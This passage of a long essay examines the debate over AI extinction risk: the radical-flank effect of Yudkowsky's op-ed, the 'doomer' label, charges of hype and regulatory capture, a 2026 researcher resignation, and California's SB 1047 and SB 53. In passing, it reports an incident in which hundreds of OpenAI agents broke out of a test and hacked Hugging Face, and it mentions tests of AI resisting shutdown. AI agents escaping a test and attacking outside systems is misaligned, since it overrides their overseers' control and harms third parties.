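Yudkowsky's agenda in the op-ed was radical, but writing for a magazine is a conventional tactic. If the result carries over to AI, the op-ed probably didn't make the Future of Life Institute look much more moderate to readers who understood it correctly. Readers who thought he was inciting people to bomb data centres might have seen that as a radical tactic, so the misquotation he resented could have done more to make the institute look moderate.

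Extreme tactics can also reduce support for a movement. Two of the same researchers, Feinberg and Willer, had earlier run six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a cause after learning of protests that were highly disruptive or harmful to others. This is consistent with the later result, because the public can turn away from a group that uses extreme tactics and towards a more moderate one with similar aims.

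*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. Participants in both read invented newspaper articles about protests. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a British university's plan to cut sustainable catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about fracking in the United States, and a radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. People in the second experiment who already sympathised with the cause also reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. If machine learning researchers behave in the same way, the op-ed would have mattered most to those who were already somewhat worried.

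Ostarek and colleagues (2024) studied a real campaign in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Within about two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more.

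The study is better evidence about real publicity than an experiment with an invented article, but it had no control group unexposed to the news. The annual United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight, so someone who followed the news closely might have heard more about Just Stop Oil but warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the conference.

In all these studies, members of the public judged campaigns that asked little of them personally, whereas Yudkowsky asked governments to end the work that many AI researchers do for a living. The studies also measured support for groups and causes, but a professor could come to prefer the Center for AI Safety to Yudkowsky while still thinking that both are wrong about extinction.

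### What the signatures can't settle

The May statement makes it hard to argue that the op-ed ruined the cause among researchers. Two months after the op-ed appeared, several hundred people in the field signed a sentence that explicitly mentioned extinction. If association with Yudkowsky had become intolerable, many of them would presumably have refused. The statement was a better measure of concern about extinction than the pause letter, because it contained almost nothing else to agree with.

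However, the op-ed didn't necessarily help just because the statement followed it. Bengio had signed the pause letter by the day the op-ed came out. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute had collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the letter. Many people were therefore willing to take a public stand before Yudkowsky's op-ed could make anyone else look moderate. GPT-4 had come out in mid-March, and Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was also much easier to sign than a demand for a pause.

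The number of signatures doesn't show whether the TIME op-ed helped or hurt the statement. Suppose the organisers approached 1,000 people and 350 signed. If 400 would have signed without the op-ed, it reduced the count by 50, but if only 300 would have, it raised the count by 50. A list of signatories also leaves out anyone who became more hostile. The op-ed may even have both helped and hurt, by making the statement look sensible to undecided researchers and giving dismissive ones something to quote.

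The argument that the op-ed did harm has the same weakness. Critics quoted the op-ed for years, but they might have found another example if Yudkowsky had left out the airstrikes. The May statement was mildly worded, yet when it appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) still raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy.

A randomised experiment could separate these possibilities better. Researchers would read the op-ed, a version without the passage on airstrikes, or an unrelated article, then estimate the risk and say whether they would sign the May statement. The difference between the first two groups would isolate the effect of that passage. It's too late to do this with people who remember 2023, but the same design would work for a new proposal.

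### The 2025 book

In its communications strategy for 2024, Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, wrote that the effects of op-eds, podcasts and interviews were hard to measure, and that it would like to try books. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a forecast as stark as anything in the op-ed. They again called for an international ban backed by the threat of force. They also wanted to outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, which would affect university researchers more directly than a limit on giant data centres.

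Even people who already worked on AI risk were divided over the book. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought its first two parts were the best explanation of misalignment available to the general public. He thought the last part, about what to do, was bad, and he was not convinced of the book's thesis because it left out counterarguments he considered crucial. He recommended it anyway. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was disappointed that the authors had not revised their views much in light of recent machine learning or properly answered earlier criticism.

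Shlegeris shows that someone can reject an extreme conclusion and still want more people to read the argument for it. But he and MacAskill knew the arguments long before the book appeared, and their criticisms were about its content. Their reactions therefore aren't evidence of how the book affected machine learning researchers who had never thought much about extinction.

The Future of Life Institute moved closer to Yudkowsky's position that autumn. In 2023 it had asked for a six-month pause. Its new *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed this too. An advocate of extreme messages could say that Yudkowsky had made a ban thinkable over the previous two years. But AI systems had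 also become far more capable in that time, which alone might have persuaded the institute to ask for more.

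## The "doomer" label and the charge of hype

Critics of the pause letter, the TIME op-ed and the 2025 book often called the people behind them "doomers". The word is mostly derogatory and refers to someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. A critic who uses it may mean that worried people belong to something like a religion, that they are advertising AI companies' products, or that they want rules that would protect those companies from competitors. Any of these charges could be true of someone without the others being true.

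### Where the word came from

On internet forums in the 2000s, "doomers" were people who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a young man who had given up on the future. So the word already suggested despair when people began applying it to those who feared AI. Yudkowsky came close to that despair on April Fools' Day 2022, when he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. The post was not entirely a joke. Many others whom critics call doomers campaign for laws or work on alignment, which suggests they still have hope.

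In the same year a group of Twitter users, most of them pseudonymous, founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. They called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, some journalists explained the dispute as one between "doomers" and "boomers".

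The "doomer" label covers people who disagree widely. A person's "P(doom)" is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists figures of 10–25% for Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, more than 80% for Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Amodei thinks humanity will probably survive and runs a company that builds the technology, while Yudkowsky wants to ban it.

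Some people have accepted the label. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who started a podcast called *Doom Debates* in 2024, calls himself a doomer. Amodei said in a 2025 interview that being called one made him very angry. His father had died of a disease a few years before doctors found a much better treatment for it, and Amodei said this had taught him how harmful delay can be.

The word "doomer" became harder for AI companies to ignore in 2025, when the Trump administration took it up. In August David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said that doomers had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that several companies' models had stayed close together. In October he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture.

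### Names for the other side

People first used "accelerationist" to describe themselves. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which names two of e/acc's pseudonymous leaders among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of what he called a long campaign to demoralise society. Like Goertzel in 2010, he argued that anyone who slows AI down is responsible for deaths it would have prevented. Critics now also use "accelerationist" for people who oppose a particular safety law but may never have heard of e/acc.

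"Denier" comes from disputes over climate change. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggested ways to reduce those doubts among AI researchers. But climate change deniers reject decades of measurements, whereas the claim that AI will cause extinction is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so a sceptic could reasonably find "denier" as unfair as Amodei finds "doomer".

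Journalists sometimes use kinder words for the sceptics than for people who warn about AI risk. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* contrasted "doomers" with "optimists".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces much of what followed. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was not a marketing stunt and that executives and senior researchers privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press.

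According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI did not understand what was at stake. He thought Anthropic did understand, but believed it had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

His posts received more than 100 million views, Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Readers also had in mind an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

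Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know how likely literal extinction was but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

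Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of a BBC report, reports that several others who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind were sceptical of the alarm. Some answered the BBC with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

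Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety company, gave the BBC a different explanation for the jokes. He said people in the industry had spent many years discussing the idea that AI might kill everyone, and had not just discovered it the week before. If he is right, some of those who joked were laughing at the sudden publicity, and their jokes are weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

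Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, at first thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his account "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. After Coxon appeared on CNN, Marcus (2026) objected at length in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies believed, but disputed that their technical skill qualified them to predict human extinction. He said he had never seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human being. Coxon partly conceded this, writing that he needed to "work on" explaining how it would happen and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to Gulf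 News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

Marcus also defended Coxon against what he called attempts to assassinate his character. One such attempt concerned how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report that Coxon had been there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Marcus complained of lies about this and noted that Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years in total. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, addressed Coxon's statements, but first joked that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" from the factory in the title.

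The critics were responding to Coxon, but some had disagreed with such warnings for years. Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023 but declined to sign the statement on extinction two months later. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he asked at the time why people who really believed in existential risk were working on AI at all. In responding to Coxon's thread, he repeated an opinion he already held, so his objection is poor evidence of backlash.

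### "Prophecies"

Andreessen made the charge of religion bluntly in a June 2023 essay, calling the movement against AI risk a cult with apocalyptic beliefs. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes the charge more carefully in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He says that people present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts when they are "better understood as prophecies", and that every such prediction depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

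Vermeer and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction, through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that each would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles. They also wrote that the threat "cannot be ruled out".

A worried researcher can reply that people can test parts of the argument. For example, they can check whether an AI system resists being switched off, or whether many agents will cooperate in a break-in that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Religious prophets seldom offer such tests. But these tests concern the early steps of the argument, in which people lose control of a system. Vermeer and Marcus mainly doubt the last step, from lost control to everyone's death, and the July hack provides no evidence about that step.

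Shendruk points out that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Her better objection is that P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", because forecasters of extinction have no past records to work from, unlike forecasters of rain or plane crashes. If everyone is alive in 2036, that will neither confirm nor refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% or a sceptic's 0.1%, so the lack of data is a reason to distrust both figures rather than to prefer the lower one.

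### Advertising by fear

People who call the warnings marketing are questioning the speakers' honesty, or at least their companies' motives. Olson's *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* describes fear as "the ultimate sales pitch". A customer may reason that a machine that might overpower humanity can also do accounting. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls such warnings "criti-hype", which he defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 for a slightly different practice, in which outside critics take a company's boasts at face value and then warn about them.

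Fear of AI may also attract staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI labs find them tempting because they help recruit certain types of people.

The newsletter Big Technology answers the charge of hype on commercial grounds. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". It acknowledges that people who speak out can benefit and may get podcast appearances and a book deal, but says this does not make the warning false.

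Employees have also insisted that their warnings are sincere. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's shares were on sale. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind accepted that suspicion of her was reasonable, since a laboratory pays her. But a commercial motive can't easily explain warnings from people who have left their companies, such as Coxon and Hinton.

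The Los Angeles Times reported that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives to investors before it sells shares, also warned of "existential risks to humanity". A company has legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, however unlikely, so the warning was probably neither hype nor an admission of danger, though either side could cite it.

Marcus believes that many people at the AI companies are sincere, but that a decade of doomer talk has made the companies richer and more powerful regardless, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. That may be true, but investors could also see that the companies' products were improving and their revenue was growing fast, so the funding alone doesn't show how much of it the warnings attracted.

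Yann LeCun argues that AI warnings harm their audience. In May 2026 he called them "extremely destructive" and said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026). If he is right about the students, the warnings harmed them whether or not the people issuing them had a commercial motive.

### Rules that protect incumbents

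Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that established companies can afford and new ones can't. Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $5 million a year. That would bankrupt a start-up with $4 million but hardly affect a company with $20 billion in revenue.

In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear that AI would lead to human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Hinton replied that his own case did not fit Ng's theory, since he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

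Hinton's reply addresses the claim that everyone who warns of extinction is serving a company, but Andreessen had already made a version of the charge that allows for sincere believers. He borrowed an economist's story about the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was sinful and bootleggers supported because they made money selling alcohol illegally. On this view, Hinton is a Baptist, and executives who want to shut out competitors are the bootleggers. The story also reconciles two charges that seem to conflict, that the warnings are an apocalyptic faith and that they are a publicity stunt. A person who sincerely holds the faith can't be staging a stunt, but someone else can profit from that faith.

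Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, Amodei replied that the California safety law his company had supported exempted any developer with annual revenue below $500 million. Such a rule burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals, though a start-up would have to comply once its revenue reached that threshold.

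The companies' behaviour doesn't fit neatly with the charge that they want burdensome regulation, either. Altman and Musk, who have both warned of existential risk, took part in a 2026 meeting at which the US government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach to AI, according to TechCentral.ie. TechCentral.ie also quotes a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or a chance to shape the rules. Ng was worried about the second of these.

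### Does the label keep researchers quiet?

The "doomer" label can't have created the split among researchers, since Hayes and Ng dismissed the danger years before "doomer" became a common word for people worried about AI. The label might still keep researchers in the middle from speaking up. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and wants companies to test their models more thoroughly may fear that colleagues will group them with Yudkowsky.

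Coxon made a claim of this kind when he said that senior people tone down their fears for the press. Zeteo's writers similarly had the impression that the employees who supported him had known the dangers all along and "had been holding it in". But Ghaffary reports that in late July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow AI development.

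People who stay quiet may have reasons unrelated to the label. An executive who sounds alarmed can upset customers and investors, and an employee may worry about their job. If Russell was right that some senior colleagues were hiding their concern in 2015, some researchers were reluctant to speak before they had reason to fear being called doomers.

Sceptics may keep quiet too. If Marks is right that senior people at AI companies are the most worried, a junior employee who finds the worry silly has a reason not to say so at work. The label can also lead sceptics to withdraw from the discussion, as when the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to answer a survey he considered doomer-framed.

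Interviews with volunteers can't show how common either kind of silence is. After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 of the 22 current and former lab employees it had recorded. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety team members were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative.

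The charge of hype more visibly affects people outside the laboratories. The writer at Talking Points Memo noticed that left-leaning critics of AI reflexively disbelieved Coxon's thread, on the grounds that the industry was just trying to scare people. The writer shared much of their suspicion but thought the response suited their assumptions too well. A researcher who hears "doomer" or "hype" first may dismiss the argument in the same way, without deciding which step is wrong.

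An experiment could measure self-censorship directly. Investigators would randomly split a group of researchers and ask one half to state their P(doom) anonymously and the other half to state it under their own names. If 40% of the anonymous half gave a figure above 5% but only 30% of the named half did, about one in four worried researchers would be hiding their concern. To find out whether the label was responsible, the investigators could show an article that mocks "doomers" to some researchers in each half and see whether the gap is larger among them.

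## Open-source and academic opposition to safety regulation

From 2023, politicians began to consider laws affecting which AI models people may build, publish or download, partly because warnings that AI might kill everyone had persuaded some of them. Researchers who found the idea absurd and had never bothered to argue about it now had a practical reason to join the debate, because a law is harder to ignore than an op-ed.

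Some proposed laws applied to any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations, called a compute threshold. Some made developers liable for harm that other people did with their models. Either provision could discourage companies from releasing open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can run or modify the model. Few university researchers can afford to train a model above such a threshold, but many study models whose weights a company such as Meta has published. If the risk of lawsuits made Meta stop publishing weights, a doctoral student could lose a thesis subject even though the law didn't mention universities.

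### The 2023 statement on openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden issued his executive order on AI and the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. It collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but thought the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

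Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, who were better known for studying harms AI already causes. Irina Rish signed too, although she worked at Mila, the research institute whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Other signatories worked for Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, all of which had a commercial interest in open models.

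The statement does not mention extinction, so it is poor evidence of what its signatories thought about that risk. They said they held different views even on how to release and manage open models. But the statement gave sceptics of existential risk and AI ethics researchers a common cause. In 2024, House Science Committee Democrats cited it in a letter as a reason to oppose a California bill to regulate the largest models.

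### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute over open weights is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six steps:

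1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that publishing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

An open model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 1% of attempts to make some poison succeed with a search engine, 1.2% with a closed model and 1.5% with an open one. The open model's marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points compared with the search engine, but 0.3 compared with the closed model.

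Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that this research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps or made different assumptions. Their conclusion leaves open how large the risk is. People who think developers should be free to publish unless there is evidence of danger will see the lack of evidence as a reason to allow it, while those who fear catastrophe will see a reason to wait, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

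Measuring marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive releases raises the poisoners' success rate by 0.2 percentage points, each looks minor compared with the one before, but together they triple the rate from 1% to 3%. A study of today's models may also reveal little about the models of two years from now, which most concerned the people who wanted new laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

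Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California means outside organisations that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. According to their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill "brought AI safety to forefront of a national movement". The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement in May 2023, so some of the people who had warned researchers about AI were now asking legislators to regulate it.

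The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, no existing model was that large. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A university laboratory that spent $1 million on computing would have reached 1% of the cost threshold for a new model.

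The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere, an exclusion that roughly corresponds to the idea of marginal risk.

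Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It then had to test the model before release, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

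The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In joint comments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised CalCompute but raised concerns about the rest of the bill.

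### How critics changed the bill

Legislators rewrote much of the bill in response to criticism. They added the cost threshold because, as computing gets cheaper, a limit based on operations alone might eventually have covered small companies. They also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which Wiener argued reflected concerns from the open-source community (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) acknowledges that the May version was flawed because someone could alter another company's model indefinitely and leave the original developer liable.

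The largest changes came in August. At Anthropic's request, legislators amended the bill so that the attorney general could not sue over careless practices before critical harm had occurred or become imminent. They also replaced a planned Frontier Model Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models, with one of its nine seats reserved for the open-source community and two for academics.

Some amendments answered objections that rested on a misreading. Before these amendments, the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology nevertheless objected that it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee that a model could never cause catastrophe. The bill also required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly lying, but Y Combinator, which funds start-ups,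 promoted the claim that developers could go to jail under this provision for failing to foresee misuse. Legislators still changed the standard to "reasonable care", which courts have long used, and removed the criminal penalty. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

### Li and the shutdown switch

The most influential academic objection came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In a Fortune op-ed on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the required "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone could shut down. She also predicted "a death knell to academic AI", because students depend on open models.

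Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. An amendment of 20 June had limited the shutdown of copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer", but the bill still required the shutdown of "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore considers it ambiguous whether Li misrepresented the bill. Her objection addressed a real ambiguity, which legislators fixed in August by adding the missing words.

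Li also wrote that the bill would punish "budding coders and entrepreneurs" who could not predict every use of their models. She misread the bill, which did not require anyone to predict every use, and such people could not spend $100 million on training. She acknowledged that universities' models fell below the threshold, but argued that they would cross it if public investment in academic AI grew enough. Most of her argument about universities depended on companies releasing fewer open models.

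None of these arguments requires an opinion about extinction. Li called the bill well-meaning, said she supported AI legislation and offered to work with Wiener on a better version. She also objected to the bill's priorities, complaining that it did not address bias and deepfakes.

### Liability and open weights

Ng objected that the bill could make developers liable for what other people did with their models. In one of his newsletters, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he criticised an early version for defining "hazardous capability" unreasonably. The August amendments did not fully resolve this criticism. LeCun, who had already called for regulating products rather than research, signed an open letter in September 2024 asking the governor to veto the bill. Surya Ganguli of Stanford also signed and wrote, "Regulate use cases."

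Supporters of the bill replied that regulating uses does not stop criminals who ignore the law. Academics who supported it asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to cause massive damage. They agreed that the criminal should be responsible, but thought the developer might be too. Whether that is fair depends on how much the developer could have done to prevent the damage. A kitchen knife maker can do almost nothing to prevent a stabbing, but the developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a user.

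The developer of an open model can't do this after release, and Brookings notes that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had not taken reasonable care when it published a dangerous model. The final bill no longer required a shutdown switch for open models but left this legal risk in place. Law professor Mark Lemley, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for companies that released open models.

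Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that the bill would "kill" open-source development, which he considered essential to research, including safety research. His prediction did not require misreading the bill, though "kill" was probably too strong for a law that would apply to a few very expensive models. Supporters did not deny that some companies might publish less. The academics' letter said developers might think more carefully before releasing models and that this "would not be a bad thing". The two sides largely agreed that the bill would discourage releases, but disagreed about whether withholding a model would harm science or prevent danger.

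### "Unscientific" and "hypothetical"

Some critics objected to both the bill's text and the fear behind it. Faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. As quoted by CalChamber (2024), they expected harm "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" and criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". They also thought the exemptions for open weights were inadequate. CalChamber is the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that also opposed the bill and had reason to publicise academics who agreed.

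Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument, telling Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. AI ethics researchers had also argued that existential risks distract from present harms. That argument fits this case poorly, because in the month before he decided on SB 1047, the governor signed more than a dozen other bills about specific, known risks from AI.

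In her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren made the stronger objection that the bill relied on guidance and standardised tests that did not yet exist. A developer can't be sure what counts as adequate testing if experts have not agreed on the tests. The bill's academic supporters thought this was why "reasonable care" was useful, since its meaning could change as the tests improved. They also pointed out that companies had already promised to run such tests.

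Trade groups sometimes opposed SB 1047 by disputing the risk of extinction, although the bill covered a broader range of harms. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quotes research to argue that language models pose no existential threat because they can't learn independently or acquire new skills. But a terrorist could misuse a model that can't learn independently, and a cyberattack could cause $500 million in damage without threatening humanity's survival.

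### The researchers who supported it

The day after Li's op-ed, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They noted that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They argued that if the danger was science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should have no problem being accountable for it. But a company that faces no real danger would still have to pay for audits and lawyers, and might delay a harmless release for fear of a lawsuit.

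The later letter from academics had about 80 signatories, many with ties to the AI safety community, including Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and William MacAskill. Signing did not require a belief in extinction risk, and the other signatories included Hany Farid of Berkeley, who is known for his work on deepfakes, and Gary Marcus, who had declined to sign the extinction statement in 2023. The signatories said they held differing views about the bill and the risks. They based much of their argument on ordinary liability law, under which companies are already liable for negligence.

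Their letter and the University of California statement show that academics were divided, even within Berkeley. They don't show how many took each side, because the signers were self-selected and most academics signed neither.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions even when the system was not used in a risky setting. He wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

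Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill only partly matched those of the academics who had asked him to. Ng and Li thought it put too much of a burden on developers, while Newsom's first complaint seems to have been that it covered too few of them. He did not mention open weights, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He shared much of the worry that some opponents considered unscientific, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

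### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley dean, to lead a working group on the most advanced AI models. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, and Newsom signed it that September.

| Provision | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
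|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Developers covered | Those whose models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Those whose models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
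| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
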